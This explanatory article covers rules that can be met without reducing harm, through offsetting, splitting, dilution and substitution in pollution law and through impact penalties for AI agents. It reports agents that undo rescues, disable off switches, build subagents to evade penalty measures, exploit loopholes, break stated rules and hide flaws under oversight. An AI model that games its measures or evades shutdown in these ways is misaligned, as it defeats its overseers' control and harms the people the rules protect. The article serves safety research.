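# Safety Rules That Can Be Met by Hedging or Offsetting

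## What does it mean to obey a safety rule without becoming safer?

A safety rule usually limits something that people can count. Environmental agencies cap the kilograms of a pollutant in a factory's wastewater, and banks cap the amount a trader stands to lose. These rules are meant to prevent sickness and insolvency, and they limit the countable thing because the harm normally rises and falls with it. A rule's *counted quantity* is what it measures and limits. Its *quantity of concern* is the harm or risk it exists to reduce. Someone can obey the rule without becoming safer if they can lower the counted quantity without lowering the quantity of concern.

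Lawyers have long known that people can obey a rule without serving its purpose. Doreen McBarnet, who studied banking lawyers and their clients, called this "creative compliance", the "practice of using the letter of the law to defeat its spirit" (quoted in Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson, *Creative Non-compliance*, 2021). The same thing happens in computer programs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a company whose lawyers look for gaps in the tax code with an AI system that earns its score in a way its designers never intended, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

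### Five ways to release 50 units under a limit of 10

Suppose a rule allows a plant to release at most 10 units of a poison a day, but the plant releases 50. It has five ways to comply.

A plant that emits 50 units of a poison can remove 45 units of the same poison at another site and report the difference, 5. People who live beside the plant still breathe 50 units. This is *offsetting*, which means taking a second action whose effect cancels the first in the count. It works only where the rule allows *netting*, which means subtracting good or opposite entries from bad ones before comparing the total with the limit.

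The owners could also divide the release among five subsidiaries, each with its own chimney and limit, so that each releases 10. We can call this *splitting*, and it leaves the air over the town the same as before.

A third way is *averaging*. The plant releases 50 units on Monday and none for the next four days, and reports a daily average of 10. Total releases do fall here, since a plant that released 50 units every day would have put out 250 by Friday. Averaging defeats the rule only if the danger depends on the dose on a single day, as with a poison that kills above a certain concentration. Some regulations therefore limit both the daily amount and the average. One US standard in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, allows factory wastewater to contain 0.26 kilograms of oil and grease per tonne of raw material on any one day, but only 0.093 as an average over 30 consecutive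 days. At steady production, a factory that discharged the one-day maximum every day would use up its thirty-day allowance before the end of the eleventh day.

Companies can also average over volume, which is usually called dilution. If a limit is set in milligrams per litre, a company can meet it by adding water. US waste law forbids companies to dilute restricted waste as a substitute for treating it. The text of the law on FindLaw, a legal reference site, also specifically bans adding iron filings to lead waste to meet the lead standard. In a letter about certain ignitable wastes, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated that simple dilution is not a substitute for treatment.

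The fourth way to obey a safety rule without becoming safer is *substitution*. The plant releases 10 units of the listed chemical and 40 of an unlisted one that is just as toxic. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a similar problem in AI regulation, where developers stay under a limit on training computation and make their models more capable by other means.

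The last way to obey a rule without becoming safer is to *avoid the trigger*, the event that brings the rule into play. Suppose the plant's only requirement is now to clean up every reported leak, and it reports none. Its record is perfect because the statement "every reported leak was cleaned up" is what logicians call *vacuously* true, meaning that there are no reported leaks that could be counterexamples.

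### A working definition

No standard definition covers all five routes, so the one below is a working definition made for the purpose and has no authority beyond that. Let an agent choose an action a to get the largest benefit U(a), under a rule that m(a) must be at most L. Here m is the counted quantity and L the limit. Write h(a) for the quantity of concern. Let a₀ be the action the agent would choose with no rule, and a₁ the action it chooses under the rule. The agent's compliance is *vacuous* when

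m(a₁) ≤ L, while h(a₁) ≈ h(a₀).

The agent meets the rule, but the harm is about what it would have been without the rule. That baseline may differ from last year's harm. If the plant's release falls from 50 units to 8 only because its sales collapse, both the count and the harm drop, but the rule caused neither drop.

The legal scholar Buell comes close to this idea in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, which observes that sanctions lead people to change their conduct. Sometimes that change is just deterrence, but Buell considers it a failure of law when the new conduct violates the law's purpose as much as the old conduct did. Buell's remedy is to ask about the actor's state of mind. The working definition leaves out intention because a learning algorithm can find an offset by trial and error, and its lack of intent does not help the neighbours.

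In general, an agent offsets whenever cancelling a unit costs less than giving it up. Suppose the plant can release up to 50 units, earns $8,000 from each, and must keep its net release to 10 or less. Releasing 40 fewer units would cost it $320,000. If removing a unit elsewhere costs $3,000, cancelling those 40 units costs only $120,000. So the plant keeps releasing 50 units and ends up with $280,000, instead of the $80,000 it would earn by releasing 10. (The plant described earlier removed 45 units, but a strict maximiser stops at 40 because removing the last five gains it nothing.) The plant would cut its release only if removal cost more than $8,000 a unit.

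When every unit released is worth the same to the plant, it offsets either everything or nothing. More often, the benefit of each extra unit tails off, and the rule can then be partly vacuous. Suppose the x-th unit is worth 10 − x/5. The fiftieth is then worth nothing, so without the rule the plant still stops at 50. Under the rule, it releases every unit that is worth more than the price of cancelling it. If it had met the limit by releasing less, the release would have fallen by 40 units. The last column shows how much of that reduction the neighbours actually get.

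| Price of cancelling one unit | Units released | Units cancelled | Net count | Share of the intended fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 35 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 35 | 25 | 10 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 75% |
| 8 or more | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The net count is 10 in every row, so an inspector who looks only at that column cannot tell a rule that works from one that barely does. Because cancelling is cheap, the limit works like a tax. The plant pays the removal price on each unit above the tenth, so the amount of poison that reaches the town depends on that price rather than on the limit.

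### Gross and net limits can both fail

A rule should sometimes, but not always, limit the gross amount and ignore whatever the agent removes. It should do so for the poison in the air, because removing a unit at another site does nothing for the people downwind.

A plant can obey a strict limit on gross releases and do more harm than before. Suppose it releases 50 units of pollutant into a lake each day and runs a purifier that removes 45, leaving 5 to harm the fish. A regulator then limits gross releases to 10 units a day. The plant complies by cutting production, but the purifier runs on waste heat from the production line, so it shuts down. All 10 units now stay in the lake, which doubles the harm. A net limit of 10 would have required no change, because the plant's net release was already 5.

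A safety rule should count pollution in a way that matches the harm. Limits on air pollution should use a gross count because people breathe what leaves the chimney, while a limit for a lake should use a net count because the fish are affected by what stays in the water. Neither count prevents other ways of obeying the rule without becoming safer. Five subsidiaries can each stay within a gross limit of 10 units while together emitting 50, and 40 units of an unlisted chemical would not appear in either the gross or the net total.

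### Violations, false reports and gamed measures

A plant has simply broken the rule if it releases 50 units, has no excuse and admits the release. AI agents also break rules this way. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested purchasing agents that were told to use environmentally certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. Twelve models committed more than 6,000 violations in total, and in 96% of these the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning before breaking it. Such violations are at least easy to find by checking the purchases against the rule.

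An audit can expose false reporting, such as a plant releasing 50 units and recording 8, but an audit of vacuous compliance finds that the records are correct.

Whether careless monitoring breaks a rule or lawfully avoids it depends on what else the rules require. According to EPA's leak-detection guide (2014), companies had reported that 1.3% of components leaked at 17 US refineries, but the agency's own inspectors found 5%. Elsewhere, inspectors found time stamps that showed one valve tested per second, and a worker who claimed to have tested 8,000 components in a day, when a well-trained team of two can test 500 to 700 valves. EPA treats careless monitoring as a breach because the regulations prescribe how to look for leaks. If they required companies only to repair the leaks they found, the same carelessness would be a lawful way to avoid the duty to repair.

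Some people do the reverse of creative compliance. When Meers and colleagues interviewed people in the United Kingdom during the Covid-19 restrictions of 2020, some admitted breaking the letter of the rules but said they had kept to their purpose. They may have misjudged the risk, but a person can in principle break a safety rule without causing harm.

A model can understand a request and still exploit a loophole in it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told language models to keep as many gold rings (or other objects) as they could while complying with a user, who then asked for "some". Handing over several counted as compliance, none as refusal, and exactly one as using the loophole. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately what the user wanted, it answered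 "more than one" every time. Most of the other models tested gave more. All the models were explicitly told to hoard, so the result is stronger evidence that they can exploit loopholes than that they are inclined to.

Vacuous compliance is a case of Goodhart's law, which began as an observation about monetary policy. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) gives the law in its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. In vacuous compliance the measure is a limit, so the agent only has to get the number under that limit and doesn't have to make it as low as possible.

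### Terms from machine learning

Much of the evidence on these routes comes from experiments with learning programs. An *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, and its *environment* is everything it deals with. As it acts, it receives numbers called *rewards*. Its *policy* is its way of choosing an action in each situation. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes *reinforcement learning* as the search for a policy that collects the most reward over the long run. Because chance affects the outcome, the agent maximises an *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible total multiplied by its probability. An expected value can be low even when the worst case is terrible. For example, a plant that releases 500 units with a probability of 1 in 100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected release of 5 units.

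Designers can build a safety requirement into training in two ways. Under a *constraint*, the system maximises U(a) subject to m(a) ≤ L, and under a *penalty*, it maximises U(a) − λm(a), where the designer picks the number λ. The two can give quite different results. For the plant that earns 8 per unit and cannot cancel anything, a penalty of 7 per unit leaves its release at 50, a penalty of 9 stops it altogether, and no penalty reliably makes it choose 10. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar result for a curved problem, in which every fixed penalty either breaks the limit or is stricter than the limit requires and needlessly lowers U(a). They add that constraints help accountability, because lowering λ relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, while raising L is a change that everyone can see.

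Neither form protects against offsetting, because both act on m. If the plant can cancel units at 3 each, a penalty of 9 on the net count no longer stops it from releasing them. It cancels every unit it releases and keeps a profit of 5 on each. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses the equivalent in reinforcement learning. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may then put it back on the belt to reduce the penalty for having changed anything.

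Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn in two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Developers then refine it, often with reinforcement learning, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. A model can learn about loopholes in pretraining, since people have written a great deal about them, and reinforcement learning can then reward it for using them.

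Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that second effect in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took 32 real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, removed the fixes, and rewarded a model for plans that scored well in a simulation of the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, they patched the rules against it, and plans that broke a patch earned nothing. The model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes, compared with 54% for the same model without the extra training, given an equal number of attempts. The model already had most of the knowledge before this training, some of it perhaps from news reports of the original scandals, and the reward brought out a little more.

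## Why do agents penalised for side effects undo their own work?

A *side effect* is a change an agent makes to the world that its task doesn't require. For example, a robot crossing a room might break a vase because it takes the shortest path instead of going around. Designers can penalise the robot for breaking vases, but they can't list everything else in the room that it might damage. An *impact penalty* avoids the need for a list by deducting reward for any change to the world, so that the agent makes only the changes its task justifies.

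Designers who penalise side effects have to measure change, and an agent can often lower the measured change by reversing something it did. This is welcome when the agent undoes damage, but in the best-known example it undoes the result its designers wanted.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each time step t the agent receives

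r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the ordinary reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The *baseline* s′ₜ₊₁ is the state that designers compare it with, the *deviation* d is the distance between the two, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. A penalty is more flexible than a ban, which matters because some tasks need irreversible changes. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a ban on irreversible change would forbid the omelette however much people wanted it. Under a penalty, the agent breaks the eggs if the reward for the omelette is high enough, and still walks around the vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly.

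Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed an early version in 2017. Their baseline was a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on (Naiff and Goel, 2023, *Low-impact agency*). Under one of their measures, the AI should leave billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, roughly as they would have been without it. Another is based on whether later events would reveal that the AI had ever run.

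The choice of facts matters a lot because every action rearranges atoms, and those changes spread. If designers counted the mass an AI displaced, a tiny nudge to the Earth that shifted the planets' orbits over a billion years would count for more than killing everyone. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP that a useful impact measure probably has to rely on some information about what people care about.

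### Three baselines

The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, so s′ₜ = s₀. It suits a world where only the agent changes anything. In other worlds, it also penalises the agent for changes that people make, so the agent can lower its penalty by preventing those changes. Researchers call this *interference*.

The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start, so changes that would have happened anyway no longer count against the agent. Doing nothing means taking a special action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

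The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced this baseline in *Conservative Agency*, partly to stop agents from undoing their own work.

### Three measures of deviation

The simplest measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the *reachability* of state y from state x, defined as the expected value of γᵣ^N under the best policy for getting there. N is the number of steps the trip takes, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. With γᵣ = 1, distance stops mattering, and in a world without chance R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. *Unreachability* is then

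d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′).

This measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything it can't reverse, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

*Relative reachability* avoids this by looking at every state x in the set of possible states S, and averaging how much harder each has become to reach:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

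Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it costs more.

*Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set 𝓡 of *auxiliary* reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had:

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) Σᵣ |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|.

V_r(s) is the most reward of type r that the agent could collect from state s onwards. Taking the absolute value penalises gains in ability as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that avoids shutdown can do more than one that is switched off, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't penalise it for avoiding shutdown.

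### Saving a vase and then breaking it

In the Vase world of Krakovna and colleagues, a vase rides on a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. The designers want it to do that and then stay put.

The inaction baseline is the world in which the agent does nothing, so the vase soon breaks there. The saved vase therefore counts as a deviation at every step until the episode ends. The agent has already collected its reward of 50, and can remove the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt, where it will break.

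In this example with invented numbers, undoing the rescue reduces the agent's total penalty. Suppose 15 steps remain after the rescue, the vase has already broken in the baseline, and the agent would need three steps to get the saved one broken too. With unreachability as the deviation measure and γᵣ = 0.99, the deviation is 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.0297. Keeping the vase safe for 15 steps incurs a total penalty of 15 × 0.0297β, or about 0.446β. If the agent puts it back, the deviation falls to 0.0199 after one step, 0.01 after two and zero after three, for a total penalty of about 0.030β.

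| β | Leave the vase to break | Save it and keep it safe | Save it and put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 45.5 | 49.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 5.4 | 47.0 |
| 300 | 0 | −83.7 | 41.0 |

Putting the vase back earns the most in every row. If the effort of doing so reduced the agent's reward by c, the agent would still do better by putting it back whenever c was less than about 0.416β, so a heavier penalty strengthens the incentive. At β = 300, the vase breaks whether or not the agent is able to put it back. An agent that couldn't put it back would not save it, while one that could would save it, collect the 50 and then put it back.

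The whole penalty comes from discounting the three steps that separate a safe vase from a broken one. Without discounting (γᵣ = 1), the baseline is fully reachable because the agent can always break a vase, so the deviation is zero and there is nothing to offset.

That escape works only if the measure counts losses alone. While the vase is whole, the agent can reach many states that are impossible once it has broken, such as one where the whole vase is in the next room. A measure that also counts gains penalises the agent for those extra options, with or without discounting.

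### What the experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested these combinations in gridworlds, small simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. Their agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and they repeated each test with 20 random seeds. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour, so a failure means none of the eight values worked. They scored the results from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best.

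In the Sushi world, a dish travels along a belt towards a hungry person while the agent walks to an unrelated goal. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0, because they took the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Every measure did well with the other two baselines. Unreachability also did well with the starting-state baseline, but only by accident. The agent couldn't restore the original scene whatever it did, so the penalty was always 1 and didn't affect its behaviour.

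The offsetting described above occurred in the Vase world. With the inaction baseline and discounting, agents penalised using unreachability or relative reachability scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 because it almost always left the vase safe, so these penalties made the agent's behaviour worse. All the penalties passed when used with the stepwise inaction baseline.

In the Box world, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest path jams the box in a corner permanently, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. The unreachability penalty failed with every baseline. Either push leaves the agent on the far side of the box, unable to restore the original position, so both paths received the maximum penalty and the agent took the shorter one. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties passed with all three baselines.

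A fourth test let the agent disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. The table combines the results of the last three tests for penalties that use the inaction baseline.

| Measure, with the inaction baseline | Breaks the saved vase | Jams the box | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | yes | yes | no |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | no | yes | no |
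| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | yes | no | yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted, gains and losses | yes | no | no |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | no | no | yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | yes | no | no |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | sometimes | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, gains and losses | yes | no | no |

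Every row contains a "yes" or a "sometimes". With this baseline, a measure that handles the box properly gives the agent an incentive to disable the switch if it counts only losses, and to break the vase if it counts gains as well.

Turner and colleagues came to a similar result by changing one part of a penalty at a time. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses stepwise inaction and charges an action a in state s

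λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of auxiliary type i that the agent can still collect after taking action a, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ has the same role as β. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards. The 30 auxiliary rewards were generated at random, so none described the damage the agent was supposed to avoid. Even five were enough to produce careful behaviour.

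Five gridworlds tested whether the agent would jam a box, bump into a person, disable an off switch, save a vase and then put it back in danger, or block a pallet that was on its way to someone. The full method passed all five tests. With the inaction baseline in place of stepwise inaction and nothing else changed, the agent failed only the vase test. With the starting-state baseline, it blocked the pallet and disabled the switch. When it was penalised only for losses, it disabled the switch. An agent with no penalty passed the vase and pallet tests and failed the other three.

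Designers built these tiny worlds to bring out particular faults, and the planning agents in Turner's comparison had a perfect model of what would happen next. We therefore can't use the tests to estimate how often a penalised agent would offset in a warehouse or an office. They do establish that the choice of baseline causes offsetting, since changing the baseline alone made the behaviour appear or disappear.

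### Stepwise inaction and delayed damage

Stepwise inaction works because it penalises the agent for each change only once, when the agent makes it. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, the penalty covers the difference between a vase on the floor and a vase on the belt. One step later, the comparison world also has the vase on the floor, so leaving it there adds no penalty that the agent could cancel by putting it back.

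However, including the agent's past actions in the comparison world can also hide delayed damage. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a belt, where it will break two steps later unless the agent grabs it first. Just after the action, the vase is whole in both the actual and comparison worlds, and with undiscounted unreachability the deviation is zero. When the vase later breaks, it also breaks in the comparison world, which now includes the agent's decision to put it on the belt, so the agent is never penalised.

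Turner and colleagues give an example with an off switch. The agent has two steps to disable it, and one auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, the formula compares that with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could still disable the switch at the second. The two options differ by only 1. If the formula compared staying on with shutting down, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on future reward. That is 250 with the γ of 0.996 they used in their experiments.

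The repair is an *inaction rollout*. The designers take the state after the action and the state after doing nothing, let both run forward while the agent does nothing more, and compare the two futures. In one future the vase rides to the end of the belt and breaks. In the other it stays whole. Turner and colleagues compared the two at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up all later steps, with less weight on distant ones:

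d_SUR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ R(sₜ₊ₖ; s′ₜ₊ₖ), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

In the belt example, R is 1 for k = 0 and k = 1, and 0 after that. The sum gives a deviation of γ², which is 0.98 when γ = 0.99. So the agent receives nearly the full penalty as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

Even with rollouts, doing nothing can be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent gets no added penalty for spilling the coffee itself. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define one for every task. Researchers have still kept using the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it because the agent is then not penalised for doing nothing, or penalised twice for the same action.

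Krakovna later told AXRP that stepwise inaction had been the wrong choice, since it also discourages an agent from closing a door it opened. She blamed the Vase result partly on the reward. The agent earned a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt and lost nothing when the vase broke. In an early version of the environment, the agent repeatedly put the vase on the belt and took it off to collect more reward, until Krakovna changed the layout.

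If the agent instead earned an amount ρ at every step while the vase was whole, it would lose that income by breaking the vase. In the invented example above, it would keep the vase safe whenever ρ was more than about 0.032β. But this again relies on whoever writes the reward to specify what matters. Daniel Filan, who was interviewing Krakovna, pointed out that people want a cure for cancer because of everything that follows from it, and nobody can write all of that into a reward function. Krakovna agreed that the problem was open.

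### An agent that builds another agent

Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself could still do. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a way around these measures. In its example, a robot earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button. Its penalty depends on one auxiliary goal, pressing a red button, which is worth γᵏ to a robot k steps away. The parts of a second robot are within its reach.

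The first robot assembles the second without legs, programs it to wait two turns and then pursue the first robot's goal, and attaches the legs last. None of these steps changes how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so the deviation stays at zero. From then on the first robot does nothing, which by definition incurs no penalty under stepwise inaction. The trick resembles splitting, except that the second robot has no limit of its own on what it can do.

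Rollouts narrow this gap. If the designers use inaction for both the baseline and the rollout, the comparison amounts to an inaction baseline once the second robot exists, and that robot's later actions can raise the penalty. But the first robot can still gain by building a second. In one of Armstrong's layouts, the first robot is penalised for coming within eight squares of the red button, so it has to take a 28-turn detour to reach the blue one. A second robot can walk straight there in nine turns, and the first isn't penalised because its own distance from the red button hasn't changed. With γ = 0.99, the reward is worth 0.91 after nine turns and 0.75 after 28, so building the second robot is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

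The first robot has to give up control for this to work. If the second robot obeyed orders, the first could get the red button pressed by shouting an order, so its measured ability to press the button would rise as the second walked past. The second robot also can't press the red button without triggering the penalty. The rule against gaining the power to do something has therefore become a weaker rule against doing it.

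A penalty on lost ability is harder to evade. If there is only one pair of legs and the first robot gives them away when it is 15 steps from the red button, its value for reaching the button drops from γ¹⁵ to zero, and it is penalised for the difference. Armstrong concludes that the trick undermines attainable utility, which was meant to keep agents from gaining power, more than relative reachability, which was meant to keep options open. He also notes that a second robot isn't essential. A robot that disables its own steering could walk straight past the red button without penalty, because it could no longer turn towards it.

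Commenters on the post disagreed about the remedy. One thought the formula failed because it treats a machine the agent built the same way as a human bystander, and that a robust measure would need built-in facts about who is responsible for what. The same commenter considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing, but realised that the agent would then have an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. Another commenter, who wrote the essay series *Reframing Impact* on the subject, answered that simple measures already work in complex environments and that responsibility is a distraction. A third found a mistake in the treatment of rollouts, which Armstrong corrected.

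Good results in complex environments don't answer the objection, because the agent may have had no way to build a helper there. Armstrong's construction shows that the formulas allow the trick, but not that a learning agent would find it. A measure of the state of the world, like Armstrong and Levinstein's list of facts, is less vulnerable when designers use it with an inaction baseline, because the penalty then counts the helper's effects as well as the agent's own.

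### Penalties on language-model agents

The evidence that impact penalties cause offsetting still comes from small simulated worlds. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents during evaluation. A few have now penalised these agents, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether the agents respond by undoing useful work.

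The closest work is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which adapted attainable utility preservation to agents that write code. For each of 300 real software problems, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches of increasing thoroughness. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten calls to a weaker model scored every patch, and the penalty was the total difference between a patch's scores and those of the least thorough patch, which served as the baseline. After each choice, the system raised the weight on the penalty if the chosen patch had a flaw and lowered it if not.

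Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29% of the problems and let through a flaw in 55% of cases. With a target of 5%, the flaw rate fell to 5.0%, but the share of problems solved fell to 14.3%, little more than the 12% solved by the least ambitious patches alone. The test couldn't have revealed offsetting, because each problem was separate, so the agent had no earlier change to reverse.

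*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied agents that edit shared code as a favour to one another while the reviewer is unavailable. A penalty for favours that broke an absent team's software cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. This penalty applied to a harm specified in advance, rather than to any change in the world.

Reachability and attainable utility both depend on what the agent could do next, so using either outside a gridworld would also require a model of the world. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write such models for nine simple games. Of 135 attempts, 134 produced a model that ran properly, but only 28 of those matched the researchers' reference model. Some mismatches may be harmless, because two sound models can divide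 the same situation into different states. But if a model leaves out the end of the conveyor belt, the vase never breaks in the baseline, and the penalty is wrong from the first step.

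## When should a rule allow one effect to make up for another?

Sometimes an agent ought to undo what it has done. A robot that opens the front door to leave the house should close it again, as a person should. A rule that forbids all offsetting takes away the robot's reason to close the door, but allowing all offsetting gives it a reason to put a vase it has rescued back in danger.

### The open door

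*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent whose task is to go to the shop. Once it opens the front door, wind will blow in and knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which stops an agent from putting a rescued vase back on its belt, gives this agent no reason to close the door. When the agent opens the door, the vase breaks in the inaction rollout, so the agent incurs the penalty immediately. One step later, the door is also open in the comparison world, and the vase breaks there by default. In the table below, P is the penalty for a broken vase, and the totals leave out every other effect.

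| Baseline | Agent leaves the door open | Agent closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, losses only | P | P |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, gains and losses | P | 2P |
| Inaction since the start | P | 0 |

In the top row, the agent leaves the door open if closing it takes any effort at all. In the middle row, the agent gets a second penalty for closing the door, because the vase stays whole, whereas it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Under stepwise inaction, the agent also never opens the door if the shopping is worth less than P, even though it could have gone out and come back without breaking anything. With the inaction baseline, it goes out and closes the door.

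### Can the task reward protect the result?

According to Krakovna and colleagues, offsetting is desirable when the effect is not part of the task's objective. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, and letting the wind in is not part of that task. Saving the vase on the belt, however, was the objective of the other task. Neither baseline separates the two cases, because stepwise inaction removes every incentive to offset and the inaction baseline leaves them all in place.

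In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to preserve the result, as in the earlier example of an agent that is rewarded at every step while the vase is intact. Designers have to describe the task anyway, so it seems reasonable to expect them to specify which effects are part of it. The paper's experiments tested for side effects and interference, but not for offsetting.

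The proposal depends on how complete the description is. Suppose a good result adds d to the deviation at each step, and the agent can undo it without effort. The agent keeps the result only if the reward for it exceeds the penalty of βd per step. If the designer forgot to include the result in the description, that reward is zero, and the agent undoes the result however small the penalty is.

A reward can also fail because of its wording. Krakovna and colleagues mention rewarding the agent either for an intact vase or for a vase that is off the belt. An agent can satisfy the second version with a vase in pieces on the floor, even though the two sound equivalent. If the deviation measure counts gained options, an intact vase still adds to the penalty, so under the second version the agent does best by lifting the vase off the belt and dropping it.

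Lindner and colleagues raise three objections that apply even when the designer describes the result correctly. First, a finished task can have bad consequences. If βd is 3, any reward above 3 per step stops the agent from undoing the result. But a reward of 10 also makes the agent willing to accept up to 7 per step in penalties for other harm the result causes, such as people tripping over the rescued vase. Second, many tasks have no finished state to reward. A robot that sorts parcels all day, for example, receives a reward for each parcel but never finishes. Third, an agent rewarded at every step after finishing its task loses future reward if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

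Designers could avoid the continuing penalty by restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent collects a reward. The baseline would then include the rescue, so the agent would gain nothing by reversing it. This works if rewards are rare, but if the agent collects one at every step, the baseline also restarts at every step and is the same as stepwise inaction.

Lindner and colleagues would prefer a baseline that uses a causal diagram to make the distinction itself. The agent would have to leave alone whatever follows from reaching its goal, but could offset anything else. A broken vase in the hall follows from the open door, not from being at the shop, so the agent may prevent it. The survival of the vase on the belt follows from the rescue, so the agent may not reverse it. This approach needs a correct diagram and a task with a definite goal, and they leave open how to extend it to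 other tasks. It would also stop the agent from clearing up harm that follows from the goal, including the vase that people trip over.

All these proposals compare the agent's behaviour with doing nothing, which can itself be dangerous, as it was for the car on the winding road. The inaction baseline also fails if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, because the car soon crashes in the comparison world. Safe driving then counts as a deviation at every step, and the agent could reduce the deviation by crashing. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe default policy, but warn that this takes a long time and isn't always feasible.

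It is therefore reasonable to leave the distinction to the reward when the task is small, someone can name the result, and the starting point is safe. Doing so helps least when nobody can list everything that matters, as in the tasks that made impact penalties attractive.

### Netting inside one factory

Regulators face the same choice when a company wants to make up for new pollution by cutting existing pollution. In 1977 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require permits with strict conditions for new or modified "major stationary sources" in areas that had not met national air standards. The Act didn't settle whether a source was a single piece of equipment or an entire plant.

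In 1981 the EPA allowed states to treat a whole plant as one source of pollution, as if it were under a bubble. A company could then install a new boiler without the permit the Clean Air Act otherwise required, if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant so that the total didn't rise. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the policy. An appeals court agreed that the bubble was unsuitable for a programme meant to improve the air rather than keep it from getting worse. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court reversed that decision because the Act was ambiguous and courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. It did not decide whether offsetting emissions within a plant protects people's health. The Court abandoned this kind of deference in 2024 but left its ruling on the bubble in place.

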